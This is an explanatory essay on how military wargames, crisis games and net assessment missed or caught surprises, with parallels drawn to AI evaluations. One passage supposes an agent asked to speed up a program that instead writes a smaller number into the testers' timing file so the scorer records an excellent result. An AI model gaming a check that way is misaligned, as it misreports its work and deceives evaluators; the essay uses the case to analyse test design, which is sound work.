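# What Military Wargaming Learned About Surprise, and What Carries Over to AI Evaluations

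## How a test can miss a surprise

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which people make decisions for opposing sides, and the results of those decisions shape what happens next. Armed forces have used wargames for two centuries to train officers and try out plans. An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, or what it tends to do when its instructions leave it room to choose. AI companies, government institutes and independent testers all run evaluations. Both kinds of test can miss surprises because they mostly cover the possibilities their designers had in mind.

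The *option space* of planners or testers is the set of moves they have both thought of and allowed for. If a staff officer raises an odd possibility but nobody assigns aircraft, rules or hours to it, the planners have not allowed for it, and an enemy who makes that move will still catch them unready.

A move can therefore surprise planners in several ways. They may never have thought of it, or they may have listed it but judged it too improbable to prepare for. Sometimes a few people see the move coming, perhaps while it is already under way, but those who could respond never hear the warning or do not believe it. These problems need different remedies. A more imaginative staff may think of an unlisted move, but imagination does little to help when a warning gets no further than a junior officer.

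### Pearl Harbor

The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor was on the list of possible moves, but commanders had discounted it, and the warnings of it were missed. On 7 December 1941, aircraft from six carriers struck the US Pacific Fleet at its base on the Hawaiian island of Oahu and achieved complete surprise. Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of military intelligence at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, wrote the classic study, *Pearl Harbor* (1962). She asked how a country with so many warnings could have been so unprepared. She distinguished *signals*, the clues that point to an enemy's action, from *noise*, the irrelevant or contradictory clues that surround them. American codebreakers were reading Japan's most secret diplomatic messages, but the evidence was scattered across agencies, secrecy rules kept some of it from people who needed it, and many other clues pointed to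 a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia.

The US military had considered such an attack for years. US carriers had staged mock attacks on Pearl Harbor in at least four major fleet exercises in the 1920s and 1930s, and they achieved surprise every time, according to the naval historian Cox (2021) in *Pearl Harbor, 7 December 1941*. In January 1941 the Navy Secretary, Frank Knox, listed air bombing first among the dangers, ahead of air-dropped torpedoes and sabotage. Two months later the officers responsible for air defence in Hawaii, Martin and Bellinger (1941), called an air attack the "most likely and dangerous" form of attack on Oahu in *Joint estimate covering Joint Army and Navy air action*. They expected it to come from carriers within about 300 miles and thought a dawn raid had a high probability of achieving complete surprise.

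By December the people in charge had discounted a surprise attack on Hawaii. Knox arrived there a few days after the attack and questioned the fleet commander, Admiral Husband Kimmel, and the army commander, General Walter Short. He reported, in the Joint Committee on Pearl Harbor Attack's *Report by the Secretary of the Navy to the President*, that both men had thought a surprise attack possible but felt certain it would fall in the Far East. Short worried most about sabotage, so he had bunched his aircraft where sentries could guard them, which made them easier to bomb. A witness quoted in *Critical Period*, part of the inquiry record, remembered Knox saying on arrival that no one in Washington had expected an attack, so Knox had either forgotten his own list or stopped believing it. *Pearl Harbor*, Northridge's article for the CIA's journal, describes a military intelligence forecast from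 about the same time that covered Japanese cruisers raiding merchant ships off Panama but not surface ships approaching Hawaii.

In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that planners "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable", an explanation that fits these papers well. A possibility that nobody has examined seriously looks strange and so seems improbable, which planners then take as a reason not to examine it.

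Warnings also failed on the morning of the attack. A destroyer radioed that it had attacked a submarine at the harbour entrance, but the admiral receiving the report dismissed it because earlier contacts had come to nothing. From 7:02 a.m., as the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center records, two army radar operators plotted unusual air activity heading for the island, and an officer decided that the planes were American. Neither commander heard about the radar plot in time. Wohlstetter concluded that having a signal, recognising it as a warning and getting someone to act on it are separate achievements. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *The Intractability of Strategic Surprise* (1996) illustrates her point with the Philippines, where news of Pearl Harbor arrived nine or ten hours before Japanese aircraft did. American commanders there had considered the routes an attack could take and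 ruled out each one, because they wrongly believed that Japanese fighters could not reach them from Formosa and knew that Japan's large carriers were busy at Hawaii.

Knox had even listed the weapon that did most of the damage, the air-dropped torpedo, second among the dangers. Kimmel had asked for torpedo nets but later agreed that they would be more trouble than they were worth. American aircraft could not drop their torpedoes in water as shallow as Pearl Harbor's, and many officers assumed that Japanese aircraft could not either. The Japanese navy did not work out a fin arrangement that made shallow drops possible until late October 1941, and according to Cox no American knew of it. Kimmel had prepared for bombs, which he expected to do far less harm to a battleship than torpedoes would.

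Historians still argue over how much of this to blame on the commanders. Cox, who is sympathetic to Kimmel, stresses that the admiral knew the base was vulnerable and kept asking for patrol aircraft and air defences that mostly never came. According to Knox's report, however, Kimmel regarded an air attack as extremely unlikely. Both accounts can be true, because a commander with too few aircraft has to prepare for some dangers and leave others. Martin and Bellinger had written that daily patrols in every direction were desirable but that the available crews and planes could sustain them only for a very short period. Guarding against a move can take far more resources than listing it. Wohlstetter gave another reason for caution in her follow-up paper, *Cuba and Pearl Harbor*: after the event, people forget the noise first, so the true signals look far plainer than they were.

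### The parts of a wargame

Wargaming has no agreed definition. The British Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) uses one that requires players whose decisions both affect the course of events and are affected by it. Under this definition, a computer simulation that runs by itself is not a wargame, though a wargame may use a simulation to work out results.

*Blue* is the side whose plan the game tests, and *Red* is the opposing side. Each group of players is a cell. A *white cell*, also called the control team, runs the game and rules on outcomes. In a closed game, which imitates the confusion of war, Red and Blue usually sit in separate rooms and send written orders to an umpire, who keeps the master map and returns reports (Mouat 2025). Each side learns only what those reports contain. Players at the US Naval War College fill in a "move sheet" that records what they are doing,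 why, and what they expect to result (Burns, DellaVolpe and colleagues, *War Gamers' Handbook*).

*Adjudication* is deciding what a move achieves. Suppose Red fires at ten Blue aircraft with an even chance of hitting each. A fixed rule can remove five aircraft every time. A *stochastic* rule, the term used in *Wargame Related Acronyms and Terms*, draws a random number for each shot, so Blue most often loses five aircraft but occasionally loses many more or hardly any. An experienced umpire can also decide the result. Fixed rules are easy to inspect, but they don't cover moves that their designers did not foresee. An umpire can rule on such a move, but the ruling will reflect the umpire's own beliefs about what works in war. The Ministry of Defence warns that adjudicators can become a "dominant player", steering a game meant to find out what the players would do.

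In *free play*, Red may choose any plausible move and may win. In a scripted exercise, Red's actions follow a timetable. A script can ensure that every unit gets to practise its job, but it prevents Red from surprising anyone. The US exercise Millennium Challenge 2002 became notorious because its organisers were accused of announcing free play and then restricting it. Even a truly free game gives limited evidence. The Ministry of Defence notes that a wargame can show that an outcome is plausible but not that it is probable, and that the game may go differently with other players, or with the same players on another day.

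A *red team* is a group whose job is to attack a plan, a system or a belief from an opponent's or outsider's point of view. It doesn't have to play a game. Its members may question a plan's assumptions, try to break into a building, or argue a case that everyone else has rejected. "Red cell" can mean either the players on the Red side of a wargame or a small standing red team, like the Red Cell that the CIA created after the attacks of September 2001. The term "red team" has spread to computer security and AI. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) gives a working definition of the AI version as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities in AI systems. The paper argues that AI red teaming has become too narrow because it looks for faults in a finished model, while the older practice also questioned whether the plan made sense.

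*Net assessment* is slower work, in which analysts compare rival sides over years or decades, including their habits and weaknesses. They try to diagnose the state of the competition without prescribing what to do about it. Pearl Harbor suggests why this is useful. American officers assumed that Japan would use its carriers one at a time, as the US Navy did, an error Cox calls "mirror-imaging". A game would not have corrected it if the Red players shared the assumption. Britain now puts the two functions in one office, the Office of Net Assessment and Challenge, which gives the Defence Secretary independent advice, according to Modern Civil Service's *Skills* (2023).

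### The parts of an AI evaluation

AI evaluations usually test a *model*, a program that has learned from very large amounts of data to produce text, computer code or commands. To see how a model acts as well as how it answers questions, testers give it *tools*, such as a web browser or a command line for running other programs. Extra software passes the result of each action back to the model, which then chooses the next one. A model that works this way is called an *agent*.

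The *task* is an instruction with a goal, such as repairing a program or breaking into a practice server. The agent works in a *test environment*, a set of computers that testers have stocked with the files and accounts the task needs. Ideally the environment is closed, meaning it is cut off from the outside world. When the agent stops, a *scorer* turns the record of its work into a result. If the task has a checkable answer, the scorer can be a short program that looks for it. For open-ended work, testers write a rubric, which lists what should raise or lower the mark, and give it to human graders or to a *judge model*, an AI system that grades another system's work.

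Some evaluations also have a *threshold*, a level of performance at which the developer has committed in advance to act. For example, a developer might decide not to release a model without extra monitoring if the model breaks into more than half of the practice servers. If it breaks into half or fewer, the commitment doesn't require the developer to do anything.

The environment and the scorer together fill the role of a white cell, but most of that work is done before the test begins. An umpire who receives a strange order can pause the game and ask a colleague. A scoring program applies the same check to every run, perhaps thousands of them, and it is possible that nobody will read the record of the one in which the agent did something strange.

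### Four points of loss

A test can miss a surprise in four ways: nobody thinks of the move, the rules bar it, the scoring erases it, or nobody acts on it. These categories are this report's own, and a single case can fit more than one.

Suppose an army wants to test a plan for shipping a brigade out of a harbour in five days. The ships are too large to leave the quay without tugs, and one private firm owns all the tugs. An enemy could stop the brigade by quietly hiring away the tug crews.

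The planners list missiles, mines, submarines and sabotage of the cranes. The Red players are naval officers and think of similar threats. If nobody thinks of the tugs, the brigade sails on time in the game, and the results don't show that anything was missing.

Suppose a Red player thinks of the tugs. The rulebook gives Red military units but no money to spend on civilians, so the white cell rejects the order, though an umpire may record the idea in their notes. Organisers can exclude such ideas without acting in bad faith. Burns and colleagues advise that designers of an analytical game may cut player activities that have no link to its research questions. This is sensible, but it would remove the tug crews from a game about missile defence.

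Or the white cell allows the order, but the computer model that works out results counts only damage to ships and piers. Hiring the crews damages neither, so the model registers no effect and the brigade sails on time. Red's good idea is recorded only on its move sheet.

Finally, suppose an umpire overrules the computer and holds the ships in port for four days. The delay goes into the final report, but the report goes to the headquarters that paid for the game, which has no authority over civilian tugs, and the plan doesn't change. The pre-war exercises against Pearl Harbor had a similar result. The carriers were allowed to attack and their attacks succeeded, but the base still lacked the patrols and defences to meet the real attack when it came.

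AI evaluations differ from wargames in one large way, which is that the tested system itself may produce a move no tester thought of. In a wargame, people play the opponent, so someone in the Red cell has to think of a surprising move before it can happen. Suppose testers ask an agent to make a program run faster, and the agent finds the file in which they record running times and writes in a smaller number. If the testers did not foresee this and their scorer reads only that file, it will record an excellent result.

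When human red teamers attack a model, the test is closer to a wargame, since people again supply many of the hostile moves. But an agent working alone on an ordinary task has no Red cell, and nobody has told it to play an enemy. Its commands also run on actual computers, whereas a Red player who orders an attack on a port only moves a marker on a map. If the testers have left a connection open, the agent's commands may reach computers that belong to other people.

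## Umpires, free play and crisis games, 1824 to 1983

Wargame designers have argued for two centuries over how much of the adjudication to write down beforehand. The argument began in Prussia, where King Frederick William III sponsored a game by Georg Leopold von Reisswitz in 1812. Two teams of officers sat in separate rooms and sent written orders to an umpire, who could forbid moves he thought unrealistic. As Schuurman recounts in *A Game of Contexts* (2019), Reisswitz's son, an artillery lieutenant, rebuilt the game in 1824, replacing the board with a detailed map and adding dice and tables to settle fights. The Prussian army adopted the son's version, known as *Kriegsspiel* ("wargame"), to train its officers.

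### Dice, tables and the umpire's judgement

The younger Reisswitz supplied five dice, and much of the umpire's work was choosing which one to roll. For close combat between equal forces, the umpire used Die I, which gave each side an even chance. Die II was for odds of three to two, Die III for two to one, Die IV for three to one and Die V for four to one. The umpire then adjusted the choice for terrain, type of troops and circumstances. A unit with three times its enemy's numbers started with Die IV, but a bad enough position moved it down three dice to Die I, so it fought at even odds. The roll determined whether the loser fell back, retreated in disorder or fled.

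*Kriegsspiel dice* (Heinemann, 2024) explains why Reisswitz wanted chance in the game. If the same attack always had the same result, players would work out the best attack by arithmetic and stop keeping reserves. Real commanders can't be sure of winning, so they also prepare for failure.

The tables were only as accurate as the figures behind them. Reisswitz based losses from gunfire on tests that the Prussian general Gerhard von Scharnhorst had run on a shooting range, presumably without return fire. The resulting casualties were so high that a group of officers reworked the rules in 1826 and published a correction two years later. Players could not have discovered the error just by rolling the dice.

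Interest in the game rose and fell. The commander of one infantry regiment stored his set as a royal gift, almost as precious as the regimental flag, and the regiment stopped playing after a session ended in a drunken brawl. Interest revived with Prussia's victories between 1864 and 1871. A bibliography used by Schuurman lists no German publications on wargames from the 1850s and 31 from the 1870s. Several of the new writers were frustrated with the tables.

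Lieutenant Jakob Meckel, a veteran of the war against France, made the most systematic complaint in 1873. He described three platoons attacking across open ground against two platoons in a good defensive position. Under the old rules, the attackers could lose a third of their men on the way, arrive with equal numbers and still have a good chance of winning. Meckel thought real troops would lose heart long before that. He blamed the practice of settling the whole attack in a single calculation, and proposed breaking it into steps. After each step, the umpire would judge the state of the troops and choose the odds for the next roll, lowering them from "medium" to "small" to "smallest" as losses mounted. Schuurman remarks that this must have further slowed an already slow game.

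Julius von Verdy du Vernois, who had run the intelligence section of the Prussian general staff, went further three years later in *The Tactical War Game*, arguing that the umpire's expertise should replace the charts and tables. He took the idea from staff rides, exercises in which officers moved imaginary troops over real ground. The umpire on these rides ruled as he saw fit but had to explain his decisions in the discussion afterwards. Schuurman writes that Verdy abolished the dice, but the International Kriegsspiel Society, a modern group that plays these games, describes an umpire who either rules outright or sets the odds for one ordinary die.

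Another officer, Julius Naumann, answered within a year that players would attribute an umpire's rulings to personal bias, and that dice made the results easier to accept. Umpires with much combat experience were also scarce.

Wargamers now call adjudication *rigid* when written rules settle every result, with or without dice, and *free* when the umpire decides by judgement. In *semi-rigid* adjudication, the umpire starts from the rules but may adjust or overrule them, much as Meckel proposed. The difference matters most when a player does something the rule writer never imagined.

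Suppose Red attacks a village with 600 men. Blue has 300 men in the village and another 300 in reserve across a river, an hour's march away by a ford. Red's commander notices a mill dam upstream on the map and orders his engineers to break it, so that the ford floods and the reserve cannot cross. The rulebook covers marching, shooting and close combat, but nothing about water.

Under rigid adjudication, the rules let the engineers march to the dam, but no rule connects the dam with the ford, so Blue's reserve crosses on time. The fight is 600 against 600, so the umpire uses Die I, which gives Red an even chance. Any other umpire would get the same odds, and if the dam would really have flooded the ford, all of them would be wrong in the same way.

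A semi-rigid umpire might give the engineers two chances in three of breaking the dam in time. He rolls an ordinary die, the engineers succeed, and he closes the ford for three hours. The printed rules then apply again, and Red now has a two-to-one advantage and uses Die III. Red's idea has affected the fight because the umpire could turn it into a late reserve, which the rules already cover. If Red had bribed the miller to spread a rumour of a flood, the umpire would have found it harder to put a number on the effect.

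A free umpire can rule without a number. He might rule that the garrison sees the water rising, realises that no help is coming and slips away before Red attacks. Or he might believe that millponds hold too little water to matter, and then Red's order achieves as little as it did under the rigid rules. But he has still considered the order, and he owes the players a reason they can dispute.

The free umpire only has to recognise a move's importance once a player has proposed it, which is easier than foreseeing the move. But another umpire may rule the opposite way, so results from different games are hard to compare. Testers who ask an AI model to grade open-ended work face much the same trade-off.

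### Newport and Midway

Between the world wars, the US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, played hundreds of games with model ships and detailed gunfire tables, and most of its campaign games were against Japan. Many officers at first favoured a quick dash across the Pacific to relieve the Philippines. The historian Michael Vlahos, who studied the college's records, argued that the games helped change their minds, because in play the fleet kept arriving too weak to fight. The alternative was a slow advance from one island base to the next, which is roughly how the Pacific war went.

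Admiral Chester Nimitz had been a student at the college in the 1920s and commanded the Pacific Fleet for nearly all of the war. In the 1960s he said that so many people had gamed the war with Japan in so many ways that "nothing that happened during the war was a surprise", except the kamikaze attacks towards the end, which nobody had visualised.

His compliment is too generous. The Japanese navy's Type 93 torpedo, later nicknamed the Long Lance, had a far greater range than the US Navy believed possible, and it did great damage in the night battles of 1942. The college's tables could not include a Japanese weapon that no American knew about. The torpedo fins Japan used at Pearl Harbor were another surprise. Nimitz was probably thinking of the broad course of the war. Even there, a move that appeared in one game out of hundreds need not have changed anyone's preparations.

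The exception he made is more informative than his praise. The games ran for two decades with new players every year, and apparently none of them ordered pilots to crash into ships. The players were nearly all American officers, with similar training and similar ideas of what a commander would ask of his men.

The standard story of an admiral overruling an umpire comes from Japan's games before the Battle of Midway. In early May 1942 the staff of Japan's Combined Fleet rehearsed the operation aboard the battleship *Yamato*, with the fleet's chief of staff, Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, presiding. When American bombers based on Midway attacked the Japanese carriers in the game, the umpire, Masatake Okumiya, rolled dice and scored nine hits, enough to sink the carriers *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Ugaki reduced the hits to three, which sank only *Kaga*, and *Kaga* later returned for the next phase of the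 game. In the battle a month later, American aircraft sank both ships and two other carriers. Okumiya himself told the story in *Midway*, which he wrote with the naval aviator Mitsuo Fuchida, and it has since been used as a warning against commanders who won't accept bad news.

Later writers, including Peter Perla in *The Art of Wargaming* (1990), have judged Ugaki less harshly. In the real battle, the bombers based on Midway hit no carriers, and dive-bombers from American carriers did the damage. Ugaki's three hits were therefore closer to the truth than the nine Okumiya had rolled. Bringing *Kaga* back was also defensible if the officers needed to rehearse the next phase, provided they remembered that the ship had sunk in the game. Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully showed in *Shattered Sword* (2005) that Fuchida is an unreliable witness on central points, although his account of this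 episode could draw on Okumiya's memory.

A different moment in the games looks more serious. By Fuchida and Okumiya's account, Ugaki asked what the carrier force would do if American carriers appeared on its flank while its aircraft were bombing Midway, and he got a vague answer. The fleet's commander, Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, then wanted half the aircraft held back and armed to attack ships. On the morning of the battle, the carrier commander, Vice Admiral Chuichi Nagumo, had no report of American carriers and ordered those aircraft rearmed for a second strike on the island. He received a report of enemy ships soon afterwards.

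The staff had thought of the dangerous move and the umpires had not suppressed it, but it was lost between the game and Nagumo's flagship. The formal order for the operation was issued on 5 May, directly after the games, which left hardly any time to change the plan. The failure to act on Ugaki's question probably harmed Japan more than the scoring, which popular accounts blame, much as critics later blamed the umpires of Millennium Challenge 2002.

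### Schelling's argument and Levine's objections

Because of nuclear weapons, planners after 1945 faced a kind of war that nobody had fought, and researchers at RAND began to game political crises as well as battles. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, a study of RAND's archives, compares rival versions of a "Cold War Game" that two RAND divisions built in the mid-1950s. The mathematicians wanted a formal game whose rules would turn political choices into numbers, while the social scientists preferred free play with as much realistic detail as possible. The mathematicians' game went nuclear several times. In one play the United States and the Soviet Union used hydrogen bombs in their early moves, and a third player, a made-up Middle East, then occupied both. The social scientists' game never went nuclear, and its players reported a crushing sense of responsibility. The study attributes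 their restraint to the game's realism. The two groups of players also differed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the rules. Still, the outcome of a crisis game evidently depends heavily on who builds it and who plays.

The *free-form game* that spread from RAND to universities and the Pentagon resembled the social scientists' version. William Jones, who helped develop it, described how it works in *On Free-Form Gaming* (1985). Two teams, usually representing governments, receive a written scenario and decide what to do. They describe their moves in ordinary prose, so no form or computer model restricts what they can order. A control group judges the results, plays every other country and writes the next situation. The game relies on the judgment of umpires, as Verdy's free Kriegsspiel did, but adds diplomacy.

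Thomas Schelling, who worked on these games with Jones, gave the best-known argument for them. In a 1987 essay, he conceded that a careful analyst could in principle work out alone most of what a game teaches. But nobody, he argued, however rigorous or imaginative, can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him", a limit he called an impossibility theorem. A game brings in an opponent who thinks differently and may think of some of those things.

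The logic is hard to fault, since anyone who wrote the list would have thought of everything on it. The practical conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a second person adds only the moves that person thinks of, and both people may miss the one that matters. Suppose any one officer has a one in ten chance of thinking of the move in the harbour example, in which an enemy hires away the tug crews. If ten officers think independently, the chance that at least one of them thinks of it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If all ten learned at the same staff college to ignore civilians, they may do hardly better than one. Two decades of players at Newport missed the kamikaze attacks, which suggests how far players can share the same blind spots.

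A planner could also get a second mind by showing the plan to a harbour pilot instead of playing against an opponent. A planner working alone could even go through a map of the port and ask what would happen if each object on it disappeared, which would lead to the tugs without any need for inspiration. Schelling's theorem concerns what occurs to people unprompted, and a systematic search can prompt them.

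In 1964 Schelling also debated crisis gaming with Jones and their colleague Robert Levine, in drafts that went round RAND's internal mail. Levine later reissued the drafts as *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991) because he thought the issues still mattered, according to the blog post *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007). In them, Schelling defined a game as having at least two separate centres of decision, neither of which knows what the other is planning. That separation produces misunderstandings, bluffs and failed threats, which one team thinking together cannot produce. Schelling compared the problem to hiding a face in a picture. The artist can't tell how hard the face is to find, because he put it there, so he has to show the picture to someone else. In the same way, a government can't judge from the inside whether its signals are as clear as it believes.

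Levine worried about what people would believe after a game, though he did not deny that games stimulate them. A crisis game starts from what he called "ersatz history", a scenario that departs from real events in ways its author chose. "Ersatz people", such as Americans pretending to be Soviet leaders, then play it. Both the scenario and the players bring in biases that nobody can measure. Players who have lived through one scenario for several days may also come to think it likely, because they have never lived through the others. Levine also expected that if a sentence in a game report could be read as a proven policy conclusion, someone would read it that way.

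Jones replied that scenarios need not be fanciful. Designers could start from the day's newspapers, add tomorrow's weapons and get a plausible crisis a few years ahead. He admitted that such games were imperfect guides to what forces to buy, but thought refighting the last war was a worse one. This is a fair defence of using games, but it doesn't answer Levine's point about evidence, because players may mistake a plausible scenario for a probable one. By 1985 Jones was warning that a series of games with the same players suffers from what they learn along the way, while using different players makes mechanical comparison impossible. He also thanked a RAND colleague, Nancy Nimitz, whose long-standing distrust of gaming had reminded him of its limits.

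### What the experiments found

The best evidence for Levine's worries came from RAND's own games. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) reported on three games that Jones had designed, each about an imaginary European crisis in the late 1960s. Levine was among the colleagues who helped with them. The designers changed the procedure for each new game to fix the faults of the previous one.

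The first game, set in a crisis on NATO's northern flank, took two afternoons and had 17 participants. Blue and Red met separately for about an hour, then sat down in the same room and revealed their plans, after which the control team ruled on what would have happened. An hour was too short for five people to agree on a plan, and because each side had just heard the other explain itself, its next secret plan was no longer based on guesswork. The second game ran for five mornings and kept the teams apart. Captains now had to get a single decision out of each team, and a member of the control team sat in to write down the arguments, especially minority views that lost. For the third game, the teams met on alternate mornings over two weeks, and Blue split into political and military sections.

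Recording minority views is a simple way to save a move that one player thinks of and the rest reject. But Averch and Lavin found that their players had little reason to propose such moves. A small team lacked expert knowledge of many fields and had "little incentive to make unfamiliar moves". Players expected a slow or indirect measure to have no visible effect before the game ended, so they concentrated on troops and ultimatums. Free play had removed the rules against odd moves, but the limited time still discouraged some of them.

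The control team caused other problems. It played every country except the two main ones while knowing both sides' secrets, and in practice it could only make those countries silent or hesitant. In the third game, Blue sent a note to an important smaller country and got no reply, while Red learned that the same country's loyalties were wavering. Both sides drew conclusions from this, and Red told the control team that it was ready to accept Blue's terms. To keep the exercise going, the control team changed the smaller country's behaviour, which made both conclusions wrong. An analyst who read only the list of moves might have mistaken this change for a finding about alliances.

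Escalation in the games was also suspect. Teams had few ways of talking to each other and no time to wait, so a diplomatic note without a troop movement tended to look like weakness. Averch and Lavin thought that real crises would probably escalate more slowly, though they might go just as far. They concluded that crisis games predict poorly and are doubtful sources of conclusions on their own, but can suggest questions and hypotheses for other methods to test. Both Schelling and Levine could have accepted most of that.

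Nearly forty years later Kesten Green, a researcher in New Zealand, did test prediction. He gave people descriptions of real conflicts and asked them to choose the most likely decision from a list. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, describes the conflicts as commercial, civil and labour disputes. Some participants, mostly students, used their own judgement. For *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) also recruited 21 game theorists, experts in the mathematics of strategic choice, who made 99 forecasts for six conflicts. Other students role-played the people in the dispute, and Green counted the decision they reached as their forecast. Role-play was possible for five of the six conflicts, and *Role Play Works* gives the results for those five. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) extended the comparison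 to eight conflicts, including the original five.

| Method | Correct, five conflicts | Correct, eight conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | 27% | 32% (357 forecasts) |
| Game theorists | 28% | 31% (102 forecasts) |
| Role-play by students | 61% | 62% (105 forecasts) |

In the first study, unaided judgement was no better than picking at random. *Assessing Game Theory* (2012), a commentary on that study, calls improvements of this size rare in forecasting research. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, adds a method in which forecasters looked for similar past conflicts and reasoned from them in a structured way. They were right 45 per cent of the time. Expertise made no apparent difference, although the experts had expected it to.

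These results support Schelling's view that interaction reveals something people miss when they think alone. Students who had to bargain with one another did about twice as well as specialists who analysed the bargaining from outside. The evidence is still limited, because the 105 role-play forecasts cover only eight conflicts, few of which resembled a war, and eight others might have produced different results.

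Green's design also doesn't test Schelling's theorem. Participants chose from a list that already contained the right answer, because Green knew how each conflict had ended. Role-play helped them pick that answer, but Green didn't test whether it would also help them think of a decision that wasn't on the list. That is harder to study, because the experimenter has to recognise a good answer that he didn't write down.

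### SIGMA

The SIGMA games on Vietnam, which the Pentagon's Joint Staff ran from 1962 to 1967, were more accurate than most but changed almost nothing. In 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's advisers were debating whether to bomb North Vietnam. The idea was that growing damage would make the government in Hanoi call off the communist insurgency in the South. Two games that year tested this idea.

The first game, SIGMA I-64, ran from 6 to 9 April 1964, with three teams of about fifteen people, two moves and free adjudication, according to the archive's description of the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* (1964). The players were mostly middle-ranking officers and officials from the armed forces, the State Department and the CIA. Specialists on South-East Asia played Hanoi. When Blue bombed the North to show its resolve, the Hanoi team sent more troops south. In the end, Blue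 could either widen the war and risk a Chinese intervention like the one in Korea, or pull back and lose prestige.

In September more senior people played a second game, among them the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Earle Wheeler and the air force chief Curtis LeMay. It ended in stalemate, again with no sign that bombing had brought victory closer. In the game, the player acting as president sent marines to South Vietnam on 26 February 1965, and in reality the marines Johnson sent landed there on 8 March.

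The Hoover Institution (2024), which holds documents from six of the games, reports that the games accurately predicted the dates of the marines' landing and the bombing campaign. The predicted landing date was off by ten days, and that closeness owes a good deal to luck, since a control team decides how far the calendar jumps between moves. The broader findings are more impressive, because the games pointed to a long war, as many as 500,000 American troops and strong opposition at home, all of which happened.

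Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, emphasise that the findings stayed the same while scenarios, rules and players changed. This answers only part of Levine's objection. One odd scenario cannot explain six similar results, but the Joint Staff organised the whole series, and its control teams had to estimate how much bombing Hanoi could endure and how long Americans would support the war. If the teams shared a mistaken belief, it would have affected every game. Jacquelyn Schneider said on a Hoover Institution podcast (2024) that the games' being right does not prove that anyone should have listened.

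The players who disliked the results attacked these estimates. LeMay thought the control team had given too little weight to air power. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, objected that the games put human emotion ahead of rational calculations of damage, and Bundy found the conclusion "too harsh", according to an article by the historian H. R. McMaster quoted in *Sigma I-64 and Sigma II-64* (2009). But two CIA officers who had played in April told their director, John McCone, that the game had underestimated opposition from the public, Congress and other countries. With free adjudication, players could always dismiss a ruling they disagreed with as one man's guess, as Naumann had predicted in 1877.

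It is partly unclear how far the findings spread. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that they got past McNamara to Johnson. They count McCone among those who lost some faith in bombing because of the games, but in late May, weeks after the first game, he was arguing that the United States should "go in hard" if it attacked the North. A former assistant said that McCone hated all wargames and attended only one session of the second one. George Ball, the under-secretary of state, did take the April result seriously. He asked his superior, Dean Rusk, why the government was considering air attacks that a recent game had shown to be ineffective, and apparently got no answer.

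Schneider argues that SIGMA came too late, because games influence people who have not yet made up their minds, and by 1964 McNamara already knew what he wanted to do. She contrasts SIGMA with the Berlin crisis games that Schelling had run at Camp David, which players remembered when a real crisis came. McMaster has suggested, more cynically, that the administration used SIGMA to make the military chiefs feel consulted. The historian Mark Moyar thinks that Johnson expected the war to be awful but feared that abandoning South Vietnam would be worse, because other Asian countries might then fall to communism. If he is right, Johnson could have believed everything in the SIGMA reports and still gone to war. The games had tested ways of fighting, and nobody had played out a withdrawal as carefully.

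A later game suggests that games are more likely to change officials' thinking when the officials themselves play. In 1983 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, John Vessey, took part in Proud Prophet, a secret game about war with the Soviet Union. It ended in a simulated nuclear exchange that killed half a billion people. Paul Bracken, who also took part, wrote in *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012) that the shock led officials to drop several ideas about limited nuclear war. This is only one participant's account, and other pressures also favoured dropping those ideas. Bundy and LeMay had also played in SIGMA, and it didn't change their minds.

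The advisers who planned the bombing of North Vietnam also disregarded warnings that did not come from games. After an attack on an American airbase in November 1964, Johnson set up a group to draw up options for action against the North. Its task was to recommend how to expand the war, not whether to. The group's own intelligence officers judged that bombing would probably not make Hanoi reduce its support for the insurgency, but the final report left out their dissent. By early March 1965, American aircraft were bombing the North.

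## Net assessment, from 1972 to AI trend reports

The SIGMA control teams had a few days to estimate how much bombing Hanoi could endure. Andrew Marshall, an economist at RAND, thought such questions took years to answer, because the answers depended on how a rival's armed forces, ministries and factories really behaved. This slower work was what he called net assessment. (The "operational net assessment" of Millennium Challenge 2002 was a database and had little in common with it.)

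### Marshall's method

Marshall gave his reasons in a 1966 RAND paper, *Problems of Estimating Military Power*. He complained that most attempts to measure military power merely listed men and weapons, although the value of a force depends on whom it has to fight, where and with how much warning. He also objected to treating a government as a single person with a single aim. He argued that future Soviet forces would result from bargaining among many organisations, each with its own budget and habits, so forecasting those forces required studying the organisations.

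In 1972 Marshall, by then on the National Security Council staff, wrote a memo called *The Nature and Scope of Net Assessments*. It proposed comparing American weapons, forces and policies with those of other countries, including how each side trained its troops, supplied them and bought its equipment. He wrote that net assessment was "intended to be diagnostic" and would not recommend how large the forces should be. This restraint is practical because analysts who recommend a purchase acquire a stake in being right about it, and because officials who disagree about the remedy may still accept the same diagnosis.

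*Program for National Net Assessment*, a memo written as James Schlesinger was taking over as intelligence chief, proposed that the council give up its national net assessments unless somebody organised the effort within a couple of months. Schlesinger soon became defence secretary. Krepinevich, a former member of Marshall's staff, writes that Schlesinger and Henry Kissinger agreed to create the Office of Net Assessment at the Pentagon in 1973. Marshall ran it until January 2015, when he was 93.

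Analysts began an assessment by choosing a rivalry, such as the one between the two navies or between submarines and the forces hunting them. They then gathered data on both sides over a long period. A paper from USAID, the US foreign aid agency, cites a 1990 description of net assessments as studying patterns of behaviour that go back more than 20 years. Next, analysts tried to explain the patterns by studying the organisations behind them, and looked for *asymmetries*, things the two sides did differently or that one side found harder than the other. The result was a diagnosis of which side was gaining and why.

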